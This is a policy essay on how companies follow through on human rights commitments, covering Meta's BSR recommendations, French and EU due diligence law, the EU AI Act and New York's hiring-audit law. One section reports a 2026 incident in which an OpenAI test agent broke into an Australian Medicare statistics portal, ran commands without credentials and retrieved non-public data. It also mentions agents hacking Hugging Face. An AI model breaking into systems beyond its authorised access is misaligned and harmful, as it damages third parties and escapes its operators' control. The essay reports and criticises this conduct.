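The four recommendations had been listed under "no further updates" because Meta said it was already following them before it replied to BSR. In the final update, Meta (2025) moved them to the completed column and disclosed the change in a footnote. The move is defensible because the work was done, but anyone who compares the two headline figures will think that Meta completed six recommendations in the last year, when it completed two.

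The word "complete" also needs careful reading. Meta defined it as full or partial implementation of its own commitments, yet reported in its final update that it had "fully implemented" all 16. Meta had accepted three of these only in part. For one, BSR had asked Meta to consult outsiders and prepare a public statement of how it understood its duties under American terrorism law. Meta (2023) marked this complete after describing its consultations and briefings, but did not mention a statement.

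Several recommendations asked only for a review, so Meta could complete them without changing anything. BSR had suggested reviewing whether to stop banning praise of dangerous organisations. Meta marked that review complete by June 2023, about six months before it announced new rules. According to Meta (2024), the new rules replaced "praise" with the narrower "glorification" and left more room to discuss elections, peace agreements and human rights. They did reduce the problem, but they came after the first months of the war that began in October 2023.

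### What Meta built and what it dropped

Meta made substantial changes. It launched a classifier for hostile speech in Hebrew. It required its own expert teams to approve new blocked terms, and later said it knew of no comparable error since. In February 2023 it began suspending Facebook users' ability to post after seven strikes instead of two. It also created a procedure for international courts to ask it to keep evidence longer, and revised the Trusted Partner channel.

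The most substantial change was a system that sends Arabic posts to reviewers who are likely to understand the dialect. Meta first studied two years of data and concluded that dialect routing would make decisions on the most serious content more precise. It had to change how its whole review system worked to build this, and launched it in November 2024, three and a half years after the crisis that exposed the need.

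| Group | Recommendations | Complete by June 2025 | Not complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content rules | 4 | 4 | None |
| Operations | 10 | 9 | Tracking hateful content by the group attacked |
| Transparency | 4 | 1 | Explaining strikes in more detail; publishing moderators' guidance; counting government requests |
| Beyond Meta alone | 3 | 2 | Funding research on counterterrorism law |

All five unfinished items would have produced information. More detailed explanations could have helped users write better appeals. Figures on government requests would have let outsiders judge how many posts Meta removed because officials, including Israel's, had asked. In 2021 Meta committed to publishing those figures, and in 2025 it was still building the system to collect them.

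Tracking hateful content by the group attacked matters most for diffuse harm. In 2021 Meta recorded how severe a hateful post was but not whom it attacked, so it could not tell whether antisemitism had increased on its platforms during the crisis. BSR asked for a way to measure this. Meta replied in 2022 that prevalence was difficult to measure in such detail and that subjective assessments risked profiling. By 2024 it had tested a method for comparing how its products worked for people of different races. In the last update Meta closed the item, citing limited resources and capacity, and other priorities.

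Measuring how often posts attack one particular group does take a large sample. If hateful posts made up two views in every 10,000 and a tenth of them attacked that group, reviewers would have to check five million random views to find about 100 cases. But Meta says it already tracks the overall prevalence of hate speech. A reviewer who has just judged a post hateful could record its target in a few more seconds, and a year of these records would at least show large changes. Concerns about profiling are weaker when reviewers label posts than they would be if reviewers labelled users.

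BSR had described the harm to people who did not appeal, but it did not ask Meta to find and cancel their old strikes in any of its 21 recommendations, and Meta did not report doing so in any of its updates. The higher threshold of 2023 will have helped some of them incidentally. Meta could have searched for these strikes, because it held records of the deleted posts and could have started with the accounts affected by a wrongly blocked term or a badly performing classifier. The search would have taken reviewers' time, and most of the people it helped would not have known that they had lost anything.

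### Checking without the company's data

Outsiders had to gather their own evidence to judge Meta's fixes. In December 2023 Human Rights Watch reported on claims that Meta and other platforms had suppressed posts about Israel and Palestine. It had publicly asked for cases in English, Arabic and Hebrew, received 1,285 by late November and judged 1,050 well founded. In all but one of those, a platform had suppressed peaceful support for Palestinians. More than 300 users could not appeal. Human Rights Watch concluded that Meta had not delivered on its earlier promises.

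Human Rights Watch warned that the cases people sent in do not show how censorship was distributed overall, and acknowledged that Meta allowed a great deal of pro-Palestinian speech. But the cases do reveal a gap in Meta's fixes. Most of the posts were in English, so neither a Hebrew classifier nor dialect routing would have protected them. The revised rules on dangerous organisations might have, but Meta had not yet introduced them.

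A year later, ARTICLE 19's *Israel and Palestine* (2024) published a letter to Meta from twelve civil society organisations. They granted that Meta had made important changes, but complained that it still removed too much Palestinian content and too little hostile speech in Hebrew. They asked for figures on the Hebrew classifier, including its precision (the share of its flags that are correct) and its recall (the share of hostile posts it catches). They also wanted evidence that Meta monitors over- and under-enforcement in a crisis. Meta had counted that recommendation as something it already did, although BSR had found that Meta had no specific measure of under-enforcement.

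The letter gives no figures to support its claim that moderation was still biased, and its signatories had no way to get them. Meta could have settled part of the argument with a small study in which independent reviewers re-judged 1,000 randomly chosen Arabic removals from before dialect routing and 1,000 from after it. Samples of that size would clearly show, for example, a fall in wrongful removals from 20 to 15 per cent. Instead, in a document dated thirteen months after the launch, Meta wrote that it expected the system to be more accurate. The engineering colleges in Gujarat provided this kind of independent check on pollution readings.

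Meta published the status of every recommendation for three years, including those it had abandoned. Without those documents, people outside the company could not have counted the recommendations it didn't carry out.

### Weak follow-through elsewhere

Benchmarks of companies' human rights conduct suggest that Meta's record is better than most. KnowTheChain rates large companies on their efforts against forced labour in supply chains. In its 2023 benchmark, clothing and footwear companies averaged 7 out of 100 on remedy, and 22 per cent disclosed outcomes for workers. In the 2020 Corporate Human Rights Benchmark, which rated large companies from several industries, nearly half scored zero on every due diligence indicator, including tracking whether measures worked.

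Both benchmarks score what companies disclose, so a brand that got its suppliers to repay workers without publicizing it would score zero, and a brand with a skilled reporting team might score higher than it deserves. Still, a company that had won back wages for thousands of workers would have good reason to disclose it, so the remedy scores are probably low mainly because there is little remedy to report.

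One explanation for this is that buyers demand that factories fix problems but refuse to pay for it. A factory can end excessive overtime by hiring more people or taking fewer orders, but the buyer sets the price and the delivery date. Anner found that the prices buyers paid factories in Bangladesh fell by 13 per cent in the years after Rana Plaza, while the same buyers were asking for better conditions. The Accord's record on repairs fits this explanation, because its brands promised to make sure factories could afford them.

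Another explanation is symbolic compliance, in which companies adopt policies and write reports to satisfy outsiders without changing daily practice. The Fair Labor Association's proposal of training courses for managers who were breaking unions looks like an example. Or the people who find the harm may simply have no budget and no authority over those who could fix it. The staff who commission a human rights review rarely run purchasing or write the software.

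Suppliers do sometimes improve, and the conditions under which they do help to separate these explanations. *Improving Working Conditions in Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2020) found that factories improved more when highly trained auditors inspected them and when institutions in their own country also put pressure on employers. *Coupling Labor Codes of Conduct and Supplier Labor Practices* (Bird, Short and Toffel, 2019) found that factories improved more if they had certified management systems, which require managers to assign responsibilities and keep records, and less if they relied on strong productivity incentives, such as piece rates. The result for management systems supports the idea that repairs need an owner, and the result for incentives supports the idea that pressure for cheap, fast output undermines repairs. Neither fits the idea that codes are always for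 show. These are associations, though, and a well-run factory may both seek certification and fix its problems.

Meta's engineers seem to have fixed what they recognised as faults, while nobody with power over budgets needed the evidence that outsiders wanted. Some managers may also have preferred that the evidence not exist, but the updates don't show whether they did. Price pressure cannot explain Meta's omissions, because no buyer was forcing its prices down. Meta made a profit of more than 60 billion dollars in 2024, so any shortage of resources meant that managers preferred to spend them on something else. Symbolic compliance does not fit well either. A company that cared only about appearances would have published statistics and neglected the routing of Arabic dialects, which users cannot see, but Meta did roughly the reverse.

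### AI companies' promises and the Medicare breach

AI developers have made similar promises. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) used public information to rate 16 companies on eight commitments from 2023. The average score was 53 per cent, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17 per cent and 11 companies scored zero. Disclosure is an especially poor guide for security, since a company may have good reasons to keep its measures secret. The commitments did not cover what a developer owes to someone its system has harmed, which OpenAI had to work out in 2026.

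That June, an OpenAI agent without the safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending during an internal test. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health statistics agency. It then broke into a statistics portal that the government agency Services Australia runs for Medicare, the national health insurance system. The agent found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. It read program files and settings, retrieved non-public data, and wrote a small test file to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

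The detailed chronology comes from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament at a senator's request. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out their contents. Dates are in Australian time.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach internally |
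| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff see the email in a daily sweep of the inbox |
| 15 September | They confirm that the vulnerability exists |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach |

OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice what its agent had done, and at least another 29 to tell the agency. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that OpenAI found the breach while reviewing past incidents, after it emerged that its agents had hacked into Hugging Face. The first delay is more forgivable because that review covered billions of training and evaluation runs. The second delay came after OpenAI knew which organisation its agent had broken into. For those four weeks, any other intruder could have used a security hole in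 the server that OpenAI knew about and the owner did not. OpenAI could not close the hole itself, so fixing it depended on telling the owner.

The email went to an inbox for messages from the public, with no named recipient. Services Australia took a day and a half to read it and five days to confirm the problem, and the news took nine days to reach the national cyber security coordinator. The company could have telephoned, and the government might have handled a tip about a vulnerability faster. Follow-through between organisations needs a named recipient as well as a named sender.

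OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) on 28 September, and its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, repeated the apology to a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. Kwon promised to notify affected parties immediately and send them regular updates, to monitor models more closely during training, and to review agents' tests back to November 2025 for other breaches. He said it is "better to inform, even with partial information". Anthropic's head of safeguards told the same inquiry that the company had found no such access to Australian government sites, and would have reported any within days. Neither company gave outsiders a way to check its promises.

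OpenAI found the breach and also decided when the victim would learn of it, much as the auditing firm and its client in the factory cases decide whether workers hear what an inspector found. The breach was far easier to deal with than a diffuse harm. It happened in testing, before any customer was using the model, and it had one victim, whose name and address OpenAI knew. The prime minister called its direct effects minor. OpenAI still took a month to send the one email needed to inform the victim. By contrast, a developer that discovers a slight bias in a hiring tool has to persuade its customers to contact hundreds of thousands of strangers, most of whom lost nothing, with news that will embarrass everybody involved.

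The Australian government has since announced plans for an AI safety regulator that could penalise companies for failing to "rapidly" notify it of cybersecurity incidents (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). Kwon had told the inquiry that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of breaches. Such a rule suits an event with a date, an intruder and a damaged server. A company that found its tool had disfavoured one group of applicants for three years would have no such event to report, so it would have to disclose the bias only if some other duty required it.

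## Legal duties and what changed when due diligence became compulsory

Some laws require companies to look for gradual harms as well as report sudden ones. France passed the first general law of this kind in 2017. Campaigners and trade unions had pressed for it since the early 2000s, and the Rana Plaza collapse in 2013 brought them wider support.

### The French duty of vigilance

The law applies to companies that employ at least 5,000 people in France, counting subsidiaries, or 10,000 worldwide. Each must publish a "vigilance plan" against serious harm to human rights, health, safety and the environment, carry it out, and report on the results. The plan has five parts, which the Tribunal judiciaire de Paris (2026) quotes from the statute in *Jugement du 12 mars 2026 dans l'affaire dite « Yves Rocher »*.

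1. A risk map, which identifies, analyses and ranks the risks.
2. Regular checks on subsidiaries, and on subcontractors and suppliers with whom the company has an established relationship.
3. Suitable action to reduce risks and prevent serious harm.
4. A channel for alerts, which the company designs together with its trade unions.
5. A system for tracking the measures and judging whether they work.

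These parts resemble the steps in the OECD's voluntary guidance, except that the law leaves remedy to the courts. Anyone with a legal interest in the matter can send the company a formal notice to comply. If the company has not complied after three months, that person can ask a court to order it to, under threat of a recurring penalty payment. A company that neglects its duties must also compensate people for harm it would have prevented by fulfilling those duties. The bill originally included fines, but France's Constitutional Council struck them out, so a company faces consequences only when somebody sues.

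### The missing list

The French government has never published a list of the companies its duty of vigilance law covers. Coverage depends on a company's legal form and on the number of people its group employs, and neither is always public. *The French Law on the Duty of Vigilance* (Savourey and Brabant, 2021) reports that two campaigning organisations, Sherpa and CCFD-Terre Solidaire, searched open data and in 2020 named 265 companies that they believed the law covered. Seventy-two of them, or 27 per cent, had published no vigilance plan. The economy ministry had also asked senior officials to draw up a list. They replied that a reliable one was impossible and estimated that the law covered 200 to 250 companies, fewer than the campaigners had already named.

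No public body routinely checks the plans. The law allowed the government to issue a decree explaining what the plans should contain, but the government had not done so by mid-2025, as Gérard-Rodriguez (2025) notes in *Eight Years of the Duty of Vigilance Law*.

Later counts report a smaller share of companies without a plan. A 2023 article republished by the Asser Institute, a Dutch centre for international law, put it at 17 per cent. Reinsberg and Steinert (2025), in *The French duty of vigilance law*, found that 93.7 per cent of covered companies had published a plan. But these counts rely on the campaigners' data, which would omit any company that published nothing and that the campaigners failed to find. If they had missed 20 such companies in 2020, the share without a plan would have been 32 per cent instead of 27.

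Publishing a plan also proves little about its quality. Savourey and Brabant report that risk maps generally named broad categories such as "child labour" or "discrimination", and that in the first year some companies described risks to themselves instead of to other people. A company could list "discrimination" in its risk map every year without ever comparing its hiring tool's pass rates for different groups of applicants.

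### What the courts have decided

Claimants sent 30 formal notices and filed 13 lawsuits between 2017 and 2024, but by mid-2025 judges had ruled on the substance of only two cases. Companies first disputed which court should hear the claims, until parliament gave them all to the Paris court in December 2021. Judges then rejected several claims because the lawsuits did not match the formal notices closely enough. In a case about a wind farm in Mexico, a judge held that claimants who had given the energy company EDF notice about one plan had to start again once it published another. Bounfour and Chatelain (2025), in *A (So Far Unlikely) Day in Court*, point out that a company could have blocked any lawsuit by publishing a new plan just before the three-month notice period ended. Both work for Sherpa, a claimant in several cases, but the Paris Court of Appeal also rejected the judge's reading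 in June 2024.

| Case | Harm at issue | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| La Poste, the postal service (2023; appeal 2025) | Undocumented workers at subcontractors | Plan too general; the court ordered a better risk map, checks and alert channel |
| SNCF, the railway company (February 2025) | Social and environmental effects of a restructuring | Claim failed because the unions had not said which risks the plan omitted |
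| Yves Rocher, the cosmetics group (March 2026) | Dismissal of trade unionists in Turkey | Damages to workers and their union |
| TotalEnergies, the oil and gas company (June 2026) | Climate change | Plan incomplete; six months to add customers' emissions |

In the La Poste case, the judges refused to order the specific measures the union wanted. They said they could find a plan inadequate, but the company had to write the new one with its unions and others. Bounfour and Chatelain think this restraint casts serious doubt on the usefulness of court orders.

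The Yves Rocher case produced the first damages under the law. In 2018 the group's Turkish subsidiary dismissed 132 unionised workers, according to Clifford Chance's *French court awards first-ever damages under the French Duty of Vigilance Law* (2026). The parent company carried out an audit and reached a settlement that most of them accepted. Eighty-one former workers sued in France, but the court ruled that 72 of them had given up their claims by settling. For the other nine, it found that the company's 2017 and 2018 plans had analysed risks at suppliers but not at its own subsidiaries. It also found that the company had known enough to see the threat to union rights, and that acting on it would have prevented the harm. The court awarded the former workers 8,000 euros in total and their union 40,000. Gibson Dunn (2026) noted that the company could still appeal.

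Social auditors mostly miss the firing of trade unionists, so it matters that a court treated a gap in a company's risk map as one of the causes of such firings. But the harm was acute, and strikes had made it public long before the judges considered the company's plan. A worker owed a few euros for unpaid overtime would hardly go to court for a smaller award that came eight years later.

TotalEnergies partly lost a case about climate change, a diffuse and global harm. Campaign groups and the city of Paris sued in 2020, asking the court to make the company cut its oil production by 37 per cent and its gas production by 25 per cent by 2030 (Quell and Corbet, 2026, *Paris court gives French oil company TotalEnergies 6 months*). The court's summary, *Jugement du 25 juin 2026* (Tribunal judiciaire de Paris, 2026), explains that the law requires each company to act on climate risks according to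 its own situation, but does not make one company answer for all the warming since the industrial revolution. TotalEnergies had counted emissions from its own operations but left out those from customers burning its fuel. The judges gave it six months to add them, with matching measures, and declined to set a target.

TotalEnergies (2026) welcomed the court's refusal to restrict its production. La Tribune's *Devoir de vigilance* (2026) reports that the company appealed in July against the duty to include customers' emissions. The company must still complete the plan during the appeal. The case returns to court on 21 January 2027.

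The judges did not require proof that TotalEnergies had caused a particular heatwave, because they reasoned that oil, once sold, will inevitably burn and release a calculable amount of carbon dioxide. AI products have no such fixed effect. The same hiring tool may be fair at one employer and biased at another, so a court would need measurements from each to say what the developer's risk map had left out. The appeal still matters to developers because most of the harm from their products occurs when customers use them, and the statute names subsidiaries, subcontractors and suppliers but not customers.

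The case also shows how hard it is to sue over a diffuse harm. Sixteen local authorities joined it, but in 2024 the Court of Appeal let only Paris continue (Gerner-Beuerle, Gomtsian and Schuster, 2026, *ESG Ratings and the French Duty of Vigilance Law*). The others could not show that global warming had done specific harm on their territory. Campaign groups can sue if their stated purpose directly concerns the harm, which makes them the most likely claimants when no single victim can show a loss.

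### Paperwork, conduct and workers

The law clearly produced paperwork, but its effect on companies' conduct is less clear. Two research teams using ratings from the same provider reached opposite results. The provider, now called LSEG, sells investors scores for companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance, based on public information, much of it from the companies themselves.

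Lafarre and Rombouts (2022), in *Towards Mandatory Human Rights Due Diligence*, compared changes in the human rights scores of 64 companies covered by the law with changes at similar companies it did not cover, which they picked from 3,424 companies in several countries. Among the 24 covered companies that had scored below the group's average in 2016, the law was associated with a rise of more than 12 points out of 100 in 2018. Companies that already scored well gained little. Lafarre and Rombouts acknowledge that the samples are small and the data flawed.

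Gerner-Beuerle and colleagues studied 141 listed French companies from 2010 to 2023, comparing those covered by the law with the rest. The law was associated with overall ESG scores 12 to 16 per cent lower at the covered companies. Scores fell on social matters, including human rights policy, but not significantly on governance, which the law does not address. Ratings from a second provider gave broadly similar results.

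The researchers suggest that covered companies may have stopped tailoring their reports to the rating agencies and concentrated on avoiding lawsuits, but their data did not allow them to test this. Alternatively, better information may have exposed old problems. The two groups' scores were already moving differently before the law, which weakens the comparison even though the researchers adjusted for it. LSEG's category scores also rank companies against one another, so if smaller French companies were catching up with larger ones, the larger ones would lose ground without treating anybody worse.

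Lafarre and Rombouts repeated their study with revised data in *Civil liability for lead firms in GVCs* (2026) and again found gains, mostly among companies that started with low scores. They now think the gains probably reflect better procedures and disclosure more than reduced harm. That is the safest reading of both studies, since the scores are based largely on what companies disclose.

The law seems to have cost companies little, although business groups had warned that it would be expensive. Reinsberg and Steinert followed 11,504 French companies from 2008 to 2022 and found no significant effect on whether a covered company made a profit. According to SciPod, a site that summarises research, staff costs and revenue did not change significantly either, though there were signs of a small dip in profitability while companies prepared. Whether a company makes any profit is a blunt measure,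 because a company whose profit halved would still count as profitable. But Gerner-Beuerle and colleagues found no significant link between the law and return on assets, which would have fallen in that case. The cost may have been low because many companies did little in response.

None of these researchers measured whether workers were better off. They would have needed surveys, from before and after 2017, of workers at the suppliers of covered and uncovered buyers. It is too late to run the earlier survey for the French law, but researchers still have time to run one for the EU's version, which companies need not obey until 2029.

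### The EU directive after the cuts

The EU adopted its Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive in June 2024 and cut it back before any company had to comply. The main changes, according to Noerr's *CSDDD* (2026), a law firm's summary, are these:

| Rule | Adopted in 2024 | Now |
|---|---|---|
| EU companies covered | 1,000 employees and €450 million turnover | 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion turnover |
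| Deadline for national laws | July 2026 | 26 July 2028 |
| Start of companies' duties | In stages from July 2027 | 26 July 2029 |
| Liability to victims | A common EU rule | Each country's own law, with a later review |
| Limit on fines | At least 5% of worldwide turnover | 3% |
| Climate transition plan | Compulsory | Dropped |

The directive covers non-EU companies with more than €1.5 billion of turnover in the EU. France can keep its own liability rule, while victims of companies based elsewhere will depend on what another member state's law allows. National courts must still be able to order a company to hand over evidence, which helps claimants who suspect a pattern but cannot see the company's records.

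Supporters of the cuts argue that the rules cost European companies too much and burden small suppliers. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2026/470* (2026), the amending law, quotes a report on competitiveness that called the related reporting rules "a major source of regulatory burden". Its preamble adds that small firms receive disproportionate requests for information, and that the largest companies have the greatest impact and can best absorb the costs. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre calls the package a "massive rollback" but still considers what remains a landmark. The French evidence on profits weakens the argument about cost, but French companies did not have to answer to a supervisory authority. The directive requires every member state to have one, although Eubelius, a Belgian law firm, notes that states need not name it until July 2028.

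A change in how companies must look for harm may matter more for diffuse harm than the higher thresholds, which attracted most attention. According to the European Parliament's *Certain corporate sustainability reporting and due diligence requirements (Omnibus I)*, a company begins with a scoping exercise based solely on "reasonably available information", then studies in depth the areas where harm looks most likely and most severe. Such information will include a collapsed building or a strike, but it will often omit half an hour of unpaid overtime a day until somebody counts it, which the scoping stage does not require.

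According to *Breakdown* (2025), an analysis of the final deal, the amendments also narrow the definition of the stakeholders companies must engage and reduce the occasions when they must do so from five to three. The definition no longer expressly mentions consumers, national human rights institutions or civil society organisations, though such organisations are often the first to notice a pattern of harm.

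The directive will have little direct effect on AI systems in use. It covers a company's partners further down the chain only when they distribute, transport or store its products on its behalf. It therefore does not require a developer to examine how employers use its hiring software.

### Three duties in the EU AI Act

The AI Act of 2024 regulates more of what happens once a system is in use. Its strictest rules concern "high-risk" systems, which include tools for recruitment, credit scoring and public benefits. Those rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The amending regulation, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), attributes the delay to late preparation of technical standards and of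 the national authorities that will apply them. Three articles matter most for monitoring, and they will take practical effect from the same dates.

| Article | Who must act | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 27: fundamental rights impact assessment | Deployers that are public bodies or provide public services, and those using AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance | Before first use, describe whom the system will affect, how it could harm them, who will oversee it and what happens if harm occurs |
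| 72: post-market monitoring | Developers | Collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, following a written plan |
| 73: serious incidents | Developers | Report to the national authority within 15 days of learning of the incident, or sooner in the gravest cases |

Article 27 of the EU AI Act leaves out most private employers. A city council that buys a hiring tool must assess its effect on applicants' rights, but a supermarket chain that buys the same tool need not, even if the chain rejects a hundred times as many people. Covered deployers must update the assessment when they consider that something in it has changed, which is better than assessing only once but depends on them noticing the change.

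Article 72 comes closest to a legal duty to look for diffuse harm. The developer must gather data "actively and systematically", so it cannot just wait for complaints. But the data are for checking that the system still meets the AI Act's requirements, such as accuracy and human oversight, and the developer need not estimate how many people the system has harmed. Deployers also hold much of the evidence. An employer must monitor the tool, keep its logs for at least six months and warn the developer of risks, but six months of logs from a small employer would cover too few applicants to reveal a three-point gap. The AI Act also does not require an outsider to check a hiring tool's results each year, whereas the Digital Services Act requires yearly independent audits of large platforms.

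Another obstacle is that comparing pass rates by ethnicity requires knowing applicants' ethnicity, which European privacy law protects as sensitive data. The original Act let developers of high-risk systems process such data to detect bias, under strict conditions. The European Parliament and Council have now extended this permission to deployers and to the makers of other AI systems, so privacy law is no longer a good reason for an employer not to check its own tool.

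The postponement also creates a gap in coverage, because a high-risk tool on the market before the new date is generally exempt from the high-risk rules until its developer significantly changes the design. A vendor that sells a biased tool in 2027 and makes no such change may have no monitoring duty under the Act.

### Can a diffuse harm be a "serious incident"?

The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. A slightly biased hiring tool could meet only the last of these criteria, by breaching anti-discrimination law.

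A three-point gap may not be a breach. EU law prohibits indirect discrimination, in which a neutral rule puts one group at a particular disadvantage without good justification. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), the European Court of Justice considered a British employment rule that 77.4 per cent of men and 68.9 per cent of women satisfied. The court thought this 8.5-point gap did not, on its face, show a considerable difference, but added that a smaller gap could be evidence of discrimination if it stayed fairly constant over a long period. That reasoning suits a hiring tool well, but a claimant would need years of pass rates to use it.

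Draft guidance that the European Commission published in September 2025 would count only breaches that interfere with protected rights significantly and on a large scale. A tool that denies 30,000 people an interview easily meets the scale requirement. A developer's lawyers would dispute whether the interference was significant, because most of those people would have had only a small chance of getting the job.

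The word "incident" is also hard to apply to a slight bias, which does not happen on a particular date, though the definition does not clearly exclude it. The 15-day reporting period begins when the developer or deployer becomes aware of a serious incident, and neither will become aware of a bias it has not measured. In practice, then, a diffuse harm can be a serious incident if monitoring under Article 72 reveals it and a lawyer concludes that it breaks discrimination law.

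Most chatbots are not high-risk systems, so Articles 72 and 73 do not cover them. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents since August 2025. A chatbot's flattery could count as causing serious harm to health if it drove a user into psychosis, but almost certainly not if it slightly worsened the decisions of millions of people.

Lawmakers moved faster on a harm that people could see. The regulation that postponed the duties for hiring tools also banned AI systems designed to make realistic sexual images of people without their consent, and systems that foreseeably do so because they lack reasonable safeguards. The regulation came roughly six months after the Grok scandal.

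### New York City's hiring-tool law

New York City regulated hiring tools before the EU did. Under Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, an employer may use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool in advance.

The auditor divides each group's pass rate by that of the most successful group. For the hiring tool with the three-point gap, the ratio is 0.90 (27 divided by 30). Many readers would find this reassuring, because American regulators have traditionally treated ratios below 0.80 as a warning sign. The law sets no minimum ratio. It covers sex, race and ethnicity but not age, so an audit would not have tested for age discrimination, the main claim Derek Mobley is pursuing against Workday.

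In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for audits and notices to candidates, searching as a job-seeker would. They found audits from 18 employers and notices from 13.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or lets the score overrule human judgement. Each employer decides whether its own recruiters use a tool in one of these ways, and does not have to disclose its decision. A candidate therefore cannot tell whether an employer with no posted audit has no such tool, considers its tool exempt, or is breaking the law. An employer whose audit turned out badly also has a reason to decide that its recruiters never relied much on the score. The EU's rules are stricter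 on this point. They exempt some tools that do only minor tasks, but never one that profiles individuals, as software that scores applicants does.

New York's state comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The city department in charge relied mainly on complaints and had received two in two years. When the comptroller's auditors rang the city's helpline to complain about hiring tools, three-quarters of their calls never reached the department. The department had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

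Two complaints are about what one would expect when applicants cannot see the harm. It is more worrying that the department found one case and the auditors found 17, because both were looking at the same companies. Something similar happened in Gujarat, where a second inspection of the same chimneys found problems that the first had passed.

Neither France nor New York required a public body to find out which companies its law covered. The French gap would be easier to close, because tax and social security offices already have records of how many people each company employs, and two campaign groups compiled much of the list from open data. The groups could therefore publish the names of 72 companies that appeared to be breaking the law. In New York, coverage can depend on whether a recruiter gave a score more weight than an interview, which no database records, so Wright and colleagues could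 not tell which of their 373 employers had needed an audit. New York could require every large employer to declare each year which hiring software it uses and, if it claims an exemption, on what grounds. Inspectors could then compare the declarations with software vendors' customer lists.
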